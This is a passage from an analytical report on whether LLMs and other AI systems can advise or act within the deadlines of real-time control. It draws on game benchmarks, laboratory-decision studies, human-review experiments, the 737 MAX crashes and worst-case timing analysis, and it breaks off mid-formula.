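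They recommended "anytime algorithms", programs that return an answer whenever someone interrupts them and whose answers improve the longer they run. Other programs produce nothing until they finish, so a robot using one has to use a default reaction if it runs out of time. Reasoning LLMs are mostly like these other programs, because they write out their reasoning before giving an answer.

In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) define the value of further computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the delay. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly to avoid a cardiac arrest. If she is not, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A computer can keep refining its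 estimate of the probability of failure, but while it does, the benefit of treatment shrinks until treating her is no better than leaving her untreated.

More computation is also worthless if it cannot change the decision. Suppose doctors should use the ventilator once the probability of failure passes 30 per cent. If the estimate is already 95 per cent, a more exact figure will almost certainly make no difference. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book. Liu's summary of part of the book, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), lists the same two cases where computation is not worthwhile.

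The stopping rule follows from looking at one more moment of reasoning. Let *Q(t)* be the expected value of the decision after *t* seconds of reasoning, if the world had waited, and let *D(t)* be the cost of the delay. The net value is *Q(t) − D(t)*, so another *Δ* seconds are worthwhile only if

*Q(t + Δ) − Q(t) > D(t + Δ) − D(t)*

For example, a decision might be worth 0.50 with no reasoning, 0.70 after one second, 0.80 after two, 0.85 after three and 0.875 after four. If every second of delay reduces that value by 0.06, the system should stop after two seconds, because the third would add only 0.05. Looking one step ahead works here because each second adds less than the one before. For a program that gives no answer until it finishes, the designer has to compare the final improvement with the value lost to delay over the whole run.

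With a hard deadline, waiting may do no harm until the deadline passes, but after that the answer's entire advantage over the fallback action is lost. If waiting does no harm before the deadline, an anytime algorithm should run until the last moment that still leaves time to act. In that case, the system in the example, with four seconds to spare, should use all four.

An LLM whose finishing time varies can't do this, so the designer has to choose in advance between a quick answer and a slow one. Let *p* be the chance that an answer arrives on time and *g* its average improvement over the fallback action. The slow answer is the better choice if

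*p(slow) × g(slow) > p(fast) × g(fast)*

If a fast answer improves the result by 0.6 and arrives on time 99 per cent of the time, a slow answer that improves it by 0.9 must arrive on time at least 66 per cent of the time to match it on average. This calculation assumes that late answers would, on average, have been worth as much as punctual ones if they had arrived on time. That assumption turned out to be false in an experiment with laboratory decisions.

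The deadline may also be unknown. If there is a 10 per cent chance that time will run out in the next second, an answer already worth 0.80 more than the fallback must improve that advantage to about 0.89 to justify waiting the extra second, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.80.

The discussion so far assumes that observations stay valid while the system reasons. Dean and Boddy point out that they may become obsolete during that time, so more reasoning can make the decision worse. A designer can have the system take readings later, but that leaves less time to reason about them.

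### The same games with the clock stopped and running

Pan and colleagues directly measured how much delay hurts performance using RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks from six types of video game. They also used these tasks to test TORSI, their coaching method. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. While a model is deciding, the game continues with the previous command, so Mario may run into an enemy before the order to jump arrives. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

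The study compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a "decision model", which scores the available choices. Both models were given the same tasks at four clock settings, and the table shows each model's average over the six games.

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Running at the standard pace | 1.5 | 13.5 |
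| Running 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Running twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six games. The exception was River, a game of steering and shooting, where Jev scored 41.6 and GPT-6.1-sol 38.0. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol's average score fell to about 3 per cent of its paused level, and Jev's fell to about 48 per cent. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to reply, during which the snake moved 21 times. It scored 0.12, equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games.

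Speed alone was not enough, however. Without extra training or coaching, the highest average score was 16.62, from StartLux 27B, which took 0.82 seconds per response. The quickest model, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. Two LLMs marketed as fast also did poorly. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed scored 5.95 at 1.6 seconds per response, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 2.44 at 7.7 seconds.

Jev did slightly better in one game, Bird, when the clock was running. Each choice in Bird is a complete schedule of wing flaps, so the bird has a plan to follow while Jev decides. Pan and colleagues suggest this as the reason but did not test it separately. This explanation would fit the evidence for planning ahead, including their finding that GPT-6.1-sol could improve Jev's play by coaching it between games.

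### Late answers can be the valuable ones

In a game, a delayed answer may fail because it arrived too late to use or because the situation changed in the meantime. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) removed the second problem by simulating a laboratory where a sample's quality does not change. A model reads noisy measurements and decides whether to accept or reject the sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting earns nothing, apart from a tiny handling penalty. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

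Because the researchers built the simulation, they can calculate the best decision exactly. They measure "decision regret", the expected points lost by not making that decision. In the first study, which ignored time, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 decisions twice, once in a fast mode that answers directly and once in a thinking mode that can reason first. Thinking cut regret from 0.268 to 0.057.

Much of this improvement came from fewer requests to continue working on a sample when too little time remained. Fast mode often made such requests when it should have accepted, which accounted for 0.189 of its regret. Thinking reduced that part to 0.043. Settings that allow still more thinking brought no detectable further improvement, and the highest raised the 99th-percentile response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

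The second study limited each decision to accept or reject and added deadlines. With a 60-second deadline, thinking mode earned 0.123 more points per decision than fast mode. With a 2.1-second deadline, this advantage fell to 0.005, because only 54.5 per cent of answers arrived in time in thinking mode, compared with 98.8 per cent in fast mode.

Those figures are timed from when the request was sent. In a further test, the researchers timed the answers from when the measurement became available, which is what matters in a plant. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5 per cent of the answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second deadline, and thinking gave no advantage.

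A third study looked at which answers were late. The researchers collected one fast and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new decisions, recorded the arrival times and then applied the 2.1-second deadline. About 45 per cent of the thinking answers met it. These improved on rejection by an average of 0.051 points, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.251. In thinking mode, the model decides how much to reason, and it used no reasoning for 96 per cent of the on-time answers. The study could not establish whether reasoning made the late answers better or whether the model reasoned longer when more was at stake.

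Anyone who measures quality and speed separately will therefore overestimate what the slow mode delivers. Let *π* be the share of answers that are valid, meaning complete and in the right format. For each valid answer, let *T* be 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if not, and let *v* be its improvement over the fallback action. With *E* for an average, the two calculations are

*predicted gain = π × E[T] × E[v]*

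*delivered gain = π × E[Tv]*

The covariance of *T* and *v* is *E[Tv] − E[T] × E[v]*, so

*overestimate = predicted gain − delivered gain = −π Cov(T, v)*

If late answers are more valuable than on-time ones, the covariance is negative and the predicted gain is too high. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which all answers are valid, half arrive on time and the average improvement is 0.2, so the predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the on-time answers improve the result by 0.05 and the late ones by 0.35, the delivered gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The difference, 0.025 − 0.1 = −0.075, is the covariance.

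In the third study, the predicted gain was 0.073 points per decision and the delivered gain was 0.023. Some of the gap arose because the study mixed easier and harder types of decision. Among comparable decisions, the predicted gain fell to 0.047, still about twice the delivered gain. The predicted gain was again too high in a repeat with 300 new decisions. Fast mode delivered more than thinking in the main study, but that ranking did not hold in the repeat.

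Designers should decide whether to use a slow answer based on the average improvement among answers that arrive on time, and they should test with the fallback action that the real system would use. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, the separate measurements underestimated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

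The benefit of thinking also depends on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. The study could not distinguish this difference from chance, though a small benefit remains possible. It also did not detect any effect of the deadline on the benefit of thinking. Sonnet's fast mode was already almost as good as Haiku's thinking mode, which may have left little to improve.

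A comparison of four models found that harder decisions took longer. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the best action in 88 per cent of the hard cases, but its typical response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy cases to 7.8 on hard ones. For Fable 5.1, another Claude model, it rose from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds. With a 2.1-second deadline, no model gained more than 0.044 points per hard decision, while the exact calculation gained 0.422. In an emergency, a short deadline may therefore remove most of the AI's help with hard decisions, where an operator needs it most.

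One way around this is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer together, and use the thinking one only if it arrives in time. On recorded answers, this rule earned 0.008 more points per decision than the better single mode, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live trial was inconclusive.

### Training models to work against the clock

A model that reasons less may win simply by acting more often. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs fight each other in a war game, first in turns with unlimited time, then in real time. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its turn-based matches but only 21 per cent of its real-time ones, and fell from first place to 17th of 18.

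The two contests had different line-ups, so a comparison between two versions of the same model is more informative. In turn-based matches, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B won 50 per cent and the version without extended reasoning won 23 per cent. In real time, the reasoning version won 42 per cent and the other won 73 per cent. In a related test, the reasoning version took 95 actions per game, while the other took 492 but issued faulty commands more often.

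Models that reasoned well did not always fall in the rankings when play moved to real time. GLM-4.6 won 71 per cent of its turn-based matches and came first in real time with 75 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the highly optimised servers that run it. Results like these depend on the hardware as well as the model.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the time pressure more precisely. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games: crossing a road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after the LLM has had time to generate a set number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the model has not chosen an action by then, a default action takes effect.

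In tests on games, a planning agent that reasoned at length and produced several moves at once averaged 0.92 out of 1 when each step allowed 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when each step allowed 4,000. A reactive agent, which chose every move within a single step, was hardly affected by the token limit, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Cutting a reasoning model short did not combine the advantages of both agents. It scored 0.01 in a test where an ordinary fast model scored 0.39, because the forced cut usually left it without a meaningful action.

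AgileThinker, their combined design, runs a planner and a fast model at the same time. The fast model reads the planner's unfinished reasoning before choosing each move, which makes the planner behave somewhat like an anytime algorithm. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as difficulty rose. AgileThinker also did best in a game run on a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes, so the result is weak evidence for how it would handle decisions due in seconds.

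In these designs, people decide how to divide the time between fast and slow reasoning. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, published in November, instead trained a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to stop. Their method has three parts:

1. The model practises in games that keep running while it reasons.
2. It receives new observations in the middle of its reasoning, so it can abandon a plan that has gone out of date.
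3. The games start slowly and speed up during training.

The trained model played variants of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. It outperformed the best method without real-time training by an average of 33 per cent on tasks it had practised and 55 per cent on new ones. In Snake, at the fastest setting of 50 tokens per step, a model with ordinary training scored 0.02 on practised tasks. The first part of the method raised this to 0.55, the second to 0.60 and the third to 0.85.

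Failures in Frogger show how the training helped. The table shows results at the fastest setting on a task none of the models had trained on.

| Training | Won | Lost through a wrong move | Lost while still reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed reasoning limit for each move | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Full real-time method | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

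A model that always waits until it is sure acts too late to avoid the traffic, while one with a fixed limit always acts on time but is often wrong. The real-time method comes closer to the stopping rule because the model learns to reason longer when it has time. It also beat a version trained to act without reasoning, so some reasoning was useful even at this pace. Still, it lost almost a third of the games, and its training depended on losing many more. The speed-up during training also requires control over the pace of events, which nobody has in a real plant.

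### From games to plants and vehicles

Games are good at isolating the effect of delay. Pan and colleagues changed the clock but kept the tasks and rules the same, so the collapse in GPT-6.1-sol's score must come from timing. This is strong evidence that tests that wait for the model to respond can rank models in the wrong order for live use. Grid operators and carmakers could therefore choose the wrong AI adviser if they rely on ordinary benchmarks.

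The scores do not carry over to operational control, because the designers chose how fast each game runs. The relevant measure is response time relative to the pace of events. GPT-6.1-sol's score of 1.5 would be misleading evidence against using it for the distillation column, which allows minutes for a response. The Nordic grid reserve allows less than a second, which rules the model out regardless of its score.

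Failure also matters less in games. RealtimeBench records the furthest progress in a game and deducts nothing for a later crash, whereas one crash in a real vehicle can outweigh years of good performance. An average score does not show how bad the worst outcomes are. The models also receive accurate text descriptions, so the tests leave out the errors and delays of cameras and other sensors.

The laboratory decisions are closer to industrial practice because they have a hard deadline and a fallback action. But each is a single choice about a sample that doesn't change, and the probabilities are known, so an exact calculation can find the best decision without an LLM. Even the crude rule of accepting the sample if its latest quality reading is at least 0.8 was right in about 80 per cent or more of cases. Few of these studies compare LLMs with the conventional controllers that already run plants,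 which is the comparison an owner needs before adding AI.

Real emergencies could be easier for AI than these tests if they develop over minutes, or harder because they are rare in the training data.

### Would faster models remove the problem?

Faster models would help with a fixed deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 with accelerated output, at twice the usual price. Of the models and settings they compared, it delivered the most value at every deadline from 4 seconds up. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet's fast mode was still the best.

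A model that answered instantly would perform about as well as it does when the game waits for it, so any improvement beyond that has to come from better decisions. When the game waits, GPT-6.1-sol averages 43.9 out of 100, far above 1.5 but also far below the target. Jev averages 28.3.

A faster model may not answer sooner. In the earlier example, where each second of delay carries a penalty of 0.06, the system stopped after two seconds with a decision worth 0.80. If it reasoned twice as fast, the first second would raise the value from 0.50 to 0.80 and the next to 0.875. That last gain of 0.075 exceeds the penalty, so the system should still take two seconds and make a better decision. Developers who make models faster face the same choice, and they may prefer longer reasoning unless the customer sets a strict time limit.

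Small trained models are already fast enough for millisecond deadlines, but it is unclear whether their decisions are good enough. If a person has to approve the advice, the model's speed may hardly matter. With the distillation column, for example, the operator takes 20 minutes and an LLM takes 30 seconds.

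## Can a person check AI advice in the time left?

A human check on AI advice is worth the delay only if the person can recognize wrong advice and still has time to act differently. People may fail because they lack time or because they defer to the machine even when they have it. They may also check the advice carefully and still miss the best action because the AI never displayed it.

### What a check involves

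Akintoye and Harrow list four steps: detect, understand, decide and act. AI advice can shorten the understanding step, but an operator who checks the advice still has to do some of that work. The advice therefore saves time only if its answer is easier to check than to find.

Suppose an AI system reports that the vapour outlet of the distillation column has closed. The operator can confirm this in seconds by checking the valve's position and the flow through it. If the system instead reports that the pressure sensor is faulty and the column is fine, the operator has to rule out every real cause of rising pressure, which is nearly the whole diagnosis she would have made without AI.

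Reaction time is a poor estimate of how long a person needs to check AI advice, because people can act before they understand much. In the driver research behind the proposed five-second review, drivers' understanding kept improving for about four seconds after they had grasped the bare minimum. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 80 metres in those four seconds.

### When regulators count a person as protection

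Safety regulators already have rules for deciding whether a plant may rely on a person. HSE's alarm guidance treats the operator as one part of a chain that also includes the sensor, the alarm and the valve or switch the operator uses. If the owner claims that this chain reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, the chain counts as a low-integrity function. If the owner claims a larger reduction, it counts as a safety instrumented system and falls under the same standard as an automatic trip.

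According to a separate HSE table, owners can typically claim that operators fail on 1 in 10 demands, or 1 in 100 at best. If the column's outlet closed once every 10 years and nothing else protected the column, operators who failed 1 time in 10 would allow an overpressure about once in 100 years. At 1 in 100, it would happen about once in 1,000 years.

HSE's guidance on alarm response sets no minimum time, but in *Why is alarm management an issue?* HSE asks owners to set alarm levels early enough for operators to carry out a defined response. If operators could respond in time only with an AI's diagnosis, the AI would presumably be part of the response chain, and the owner would have to show how often it fails.

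In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, the consultant Bridges (2017) says operators should have more than 5 minutes if they can solve the problem from the control room and more than 10 if they have to go into the plant. The 50 per cent rule also applies, which leaves the column's operator 4.4 minutes. That is too short even by Bridges's minimums, which are far less demanding than the usual 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm.

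Bridges also rules out relying on operators to correct problems they caused, since the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may remain. The same reasoning should apply to operators who have just followed bad AI advice.

Nuclear engineers have a standard for this decision, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set the minimum times designers had to allow for an operator to act, and helped them decide which actions had to be automatic. It allowed a manual action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track response times.

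In its review plan, the NRC (2016) cautions that the time intervals in an older edition came from tests with analogue controls and may be inaccurate for digital control rooms. It asks owners to produce their own evidence:

1. Engineers work out the time available and estimate the time for each task, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure or starting a pump.
2. A separate team checks the estimate.
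3. Operating crews carry out the action in real time on a simulator of the plant.
4. The crews' average must not exceed the estimate, and every crew's time plus a safety margin must be less than the time available.

Suppose four crews take 18, 20, 22 and 32 minutes, the margin is 10 minutes and 40 minutes are available. The average is 23 minutes, but the slowest crew needs 42 with the margin, so the action fails the time requirement. The owner has to change the design and should consider automation. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from a single plausible operator error. For AI advice, the margin would have to include the time to notice a wrong recommendation and undo its effects.

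An older case shows why the simulator matters. The owner of the Salem 2 reactor changed how operators switched the emergency cooling to a new water supply and assumed they had 11.3 minutes to do it. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the evidence was inadequate for the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the analysis left out operator errors.

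An owner could use the same kind of test for crews who use an AI adviser, but the simulator would have to reproduce the AI's mistakes as well as the plant's failures.

### The few seconds assumed for 737 MAX pilots

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was not AI, and it acted instead of advising, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and correct MCAS errors almost at once.

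The *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the four-second assumption followed accepted certification standards, so the weakness went beyond Boeing.

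The US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the heavier controls and the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down, but not the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off a vibrating control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

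On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began to counter it with the trim switches about 12 seconds after the push began, and only partly succeeded. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed again. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 pushes in six minutes, or at least one every 18 seconds on average.

Both crews acted repeatedly, so slow reflexes do not explain the crashes. They lacked a quick way to see which problem came first and which procedure applied. The same fault occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew survived. The House committee credits a third pilot in the cockpit, who recognised the problem and told the others which switches would cut power to the tail motor.

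The Ethiopian crew apparently used those switches too. This would have worked earlier, but by then the nose-down setting was so strong that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

Even after the first crash, the US aviation regulator concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react within 10 seconds if they followed its new instructions, according to the committee's chair, quoted in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

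The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider every alert that may accompany a failure, and that regulators develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. Both recommendations also suit AI, because a faulty sensor can both cause an AI to give wrong advice and set off many alarms. A test that shows operators the wrong advice without those alarms would therefore underestimate how long they need to reject it.

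### Doctors who decided before the AI did

Trauma teams have minutes or less to make decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support with 35 clinicians trained in trauma care. Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases and decided whether the injured patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a recorded report of the findings, which lasted 91 seconds on average, and then had 30 more seconds to decide.

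Three cases had no AI. In three others, a display organised the findings as the voice reported them. In the other six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation when the voice stopped. The researchers controlled what the "AI" displayed and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Information with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by 80 per cent compared with no AI. Clinicians were right about 55 per cent of the time without AI and 64 to 68 per cent of the time with both information and recommendations. Information alone brought no statistically clear improvement, but the study also found no statistically clear difference between it and information with recommendations. Neither display measurably changed how long the clinicians took.

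In 134 of 408 decisions, the recommendation came too late to matter because the clinician had already answered and moved on to the next case. Clinicians seldom changed an answer they had already given. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation that contradicted them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31 cases.

Some of the improvement may have had a cause other than the recommendations. Among final answers chosen before the voice stopped, 64 per cent were right in cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical until then. Part of that gap arises because the early group excludes clinicians who later corrected an error. The experiment is still encouraging for AI advice, since trained people gained from an imperfect system without slowing down. However, it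 tested individuals at a screen, not teams around a patient.

### Time pressure and deference

Whether people under pressure trust advice too much or too little seems to depend on when they see it. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's predictions at the start, and participants were better at adjusting away from wrong ones when they had more time. Cao and colleagues let participants decide first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation.

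In both cases, people in a hurry favoured whatever came first, so a deadline can make them accept bad advice that arrives early and ignore good advice that arrives late. In the third experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found that recommendations shown first led to faster decisions under time pressure, with similar accuracy. That helps when seconds count, but people may then accept bad advice, a risk Rastogi's participants also faced.

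People can also defer to an AI when they can see the evidence against it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of 10 patients and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases came with an AI prediction of an emergency, some with notes that highlighted relevant data, some with both and some with neither.

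Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, which probably means that participants became more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. Participants followed the solid red bar showing the AI's estimate, and the notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction.

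The university mentions no time limit, and the contrary evidence was on the same screen, so a longer review might not have helped. The trauma clinicians deferred to the AI much less. They had more training in the decision, and most had formed an opinion before the AI gave its advice. This suggests that people check AI advice most reliably when they could have made the decision alone, which is also when they need the advice least.

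### The triage trap

Even a careful, sceptical reviewer can fail if the AI has removed the right answer before the review begins. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights one building. The commander can approve or refuse that target but sees no others. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, where people see several options and give too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

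In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system searched a hotel's surveillance feeds for a person. The person lowered their head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system ranked the feed showing this below others with more confident matches, so the analysts did not look at it. One of them found the person only by rewinding the footage by hand, after another sensor suggested that someone had left.

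Suppose an AI adviser gives a grid operator a list of 3 out of 40 possible switching actions, and the 3 include a safe one in 95 per cent of emergencies. An operator who chooses only from the list will fail in at least 5 per cent of emergencies, however well she checks each item. Ordinary measures of over-reliance would miss these failures, because the operator never had good advice to accept or bad advice to reject.

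Talbert wants military rules to specify when a system must display alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty. Talbert argues from examples and gives no measurements of how often AI hides the best option. Every display leaves something out, including the alarm screens operators have used for decades. A person working without AI may also never think of the best action.

A more serious difficulty is that the 737 MAX crews needed the opposite. They had too many warnings, and the NTSB recommended tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action, deliberately narrowing their choices. This makes sense when the operator must take a safe, reversible step within the first few seconds, such as cutting power to a motor. For an attack on a building, an overlooked alternative may matter more than the delay, though Talbert accepts that missile defence leaves too little time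 for the same scrutiny.

### Which remedies save time

Most remedies for poor checking take time from the decision they are meant to improve.

| Remedy | Effect on time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommendation | Costs reading time | People may ignore the explanation |
| Show information only | No measurable change in trauma care | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Recommend before the person decides | Saves time | Wrong advice is harder to abandon |
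| Recommend after the person decides | Costs time | People under pressure keep their first answer |
| Display alternatives | Costs time to compare them | The list may still omit the best one |
| Practise the response | Saves time in the emergency | Needs regular drills |
| Warn earlier | Adds to the time available | More false alarms |

Explanations are the least promising aid in urgent work. They had little influence in the nursing experiment, and Mastrianni and colleagues report that over-reliance fell with explanations in some other studies and rose in others. Directing the operator to one decisive reading, such as the position of the column's valve, is more promising because the operator can check it independently.

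Talbert's other proposals also deliberately slow the decision. Analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the AI's confidence score, and commanders would give a one-sentence reason for each attack. These steps could reduce deference to the AI when there are minutes to decide, but they would be useless against a threat that leaves five seconds.

Training lets operators do some of the work before time is short. Bridges recommends practising until operators fail to respond in time in fewer than 1 in 10 attempts, which may take one drill per operator per alarm each year. At that rate, a plant with 20 operators and 30 such alarms would need 600 drills a year. The Ohio State team argues that brief training in the technology is not enough and that organisations should test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs badly.

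Earlier warnings help only if the problem shows signs in advance. Lowering the column's alarm from 0.9 to 0.7 barg would add just 24 seconds, because the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute. Even an alarm at the moment the valve closed would leave the operator only 9.4 minutes. To leave 20 minutes, an AI system would have to predict the closure at least 10.6 minutes before it happened, and a valve that fails suddenly may show no signs beforehand.

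Where prediction is possible, false alarms limit its value. Suppose a model checks the column every hour and wrongly predicts a closure once in 1,000 checks. It would raise about 88 false alarms in 10 years, compared with one real closure. An operator who has investigated dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a correct one.

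## Can an AI system's response time and errors be bounded?

If nobody has time to check an AI system's output, engineers need some other assurance that it will arrive in time and do no harm. They can look for a guarantee about the AI itself, or build a surrounding system that stays safe when the AI is late or wrong. Engineers can get some guarantees for small neural networks but hardly any for LLMs, so an LLM's safety in fast control depends on the surrounding system.

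### The longest running time

An average response time does not show how many decisions are late. A controller that makes 10 decisions a second, with 99.9 per cent of them on time, still makes 864 late decisions a day. These may come in clusters, because whatever slows one decision often slows the next.

Engineers therefore want the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given computer. Most of industry simply measured it when Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*. They warn that the longest measured run will generally be shorter than the longest possible one, because testers cannot try every input and every state of the processor. Static analysis instead calculates an upper limit without running the program:

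1. A tool maps the paths that the program can take.
2. It finds the greatest number of times that each loop can repeat.
3. Using a model of the processor, it works out the longest time that each block of instructions can take.
4. It combines these into the largest possible total.

The calculation in step 4 is

*upper limit = maximum of Σ xᵢ × tᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the number of times block *i* runs and *tᵢ* is its longest time. No method can do this for every conceivable program, so programmers of real-time systems avoid loops without a fixed limit.

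A limit on running time must never be below the true maximum, but it can be wastefully far above it. If a loop repeats 100 times and each pass takes at most 2 microseconds, 200 microseconds is a safe limit. But if only the first pass can take 2 microseconds and the others take 1, the true maximum is 101 microseconds.

Modern processors make the analysis harder because they predict which instructions they will need next. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a processor that could run a whole program more slowly after finding one instruction quickly, because it used the time gained to fetch the wrong instructions. An analyst therefore cannot just assume the slowest case at every step. Manufacturers also seldom publish enough detail to confirm that the tool's model of the processor is right.

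### Small networks and LLMs

Many small neural networks suit worst-case timing analysis because they do the same calculation for every input. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) turn trained networks into ordinary C code for aircraft computers, and a standard tool can then estimate the code's worst-case execution time. Their version spreads the work over several processor cores, which can slow each other down when they use the same memory. Their estimate includes a safety margin for this slowdown, but they do not analyse the interference itself, so the estimate is reliable only if the margin is large enough.

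Other programs running on the same hardware can slow an AI system past its time limit. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran a small image-recognition network on a circuit board with a limit of 100 milliseconds per answer. On the main processor, an answer took 14.5 milliseconds on average when nothing else was running. When other programs competed for the board, the average rose to 104 milliseconds, and one answer in 100 took 165 milliseconds or more. The outputs were identical in both conditions, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delay.

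On the board's graphics processor (GPU), 99 per cent of answers took less than 11 milliseconds under the same load. That is a wide margin, but the measurement does not prove that response time is bounded. *MultiVic* (2025), which presents a processor designed for predictable timing, warns that GPUs are fast but not time-predictable, partly because of interference in shared memory.

An LLM's response time depends on the length of its answer. That length is unknown when a request arrives, and an upper limit on it is especially hard to predict, according to *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025). Developers can cap the length, but a reasoning model may then stop before it reaches a decision. If the LLM runs on a remote server, a broken network connection can also delay the answer indefinitely.

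The usual remedy is to set a deadline and prepare a fallback action. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) describes LLMs that run on a local workstation and advise a driver. The researchers timed each model 300 times and set its deadline at the slowest run, 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 milliseconds for the largest. An LLM with a carefully structured prompt and its own hardware can therefore be quite fast.

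Those deadlines are not proven limits, however. If 1 per cent of all runs took longer than the deadline, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none of them in 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The code that handles a missed deadline provides the protection, by limiting the whole system's response time to the deadline plus the time the fallback needs, whatever the LLM does.

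### When many requests arrive together

An LLM that meets its deadline in a test with few requests may miss it on a busy server. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small LLM, on a single GPU. They sent either 8 or 56 requests at the same moment and allowed 45 seconds for each answer.

| Measure | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the server, in tokens per second | 140 | 438 |
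| Speed of each thinking answer, in tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average arrival of a thinking answer | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of a fast answer | 2.6 s | 14.2 s |
| Fast answers on time | 100% | 100% |

The busy server produced about three times as much output, the usual measure of a server's efficiency, but divided it among seven times as many requests. Only one of its 72 sampled thinking answers met the deadline. Even with 8 requests, about a fifth of the answers were late, although the average answer arrived more than 5 seconds early.

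An answer of *n* tokens meets a deadline of *s* seconds only if roughly

*n ≤ r × (s − t₀)*

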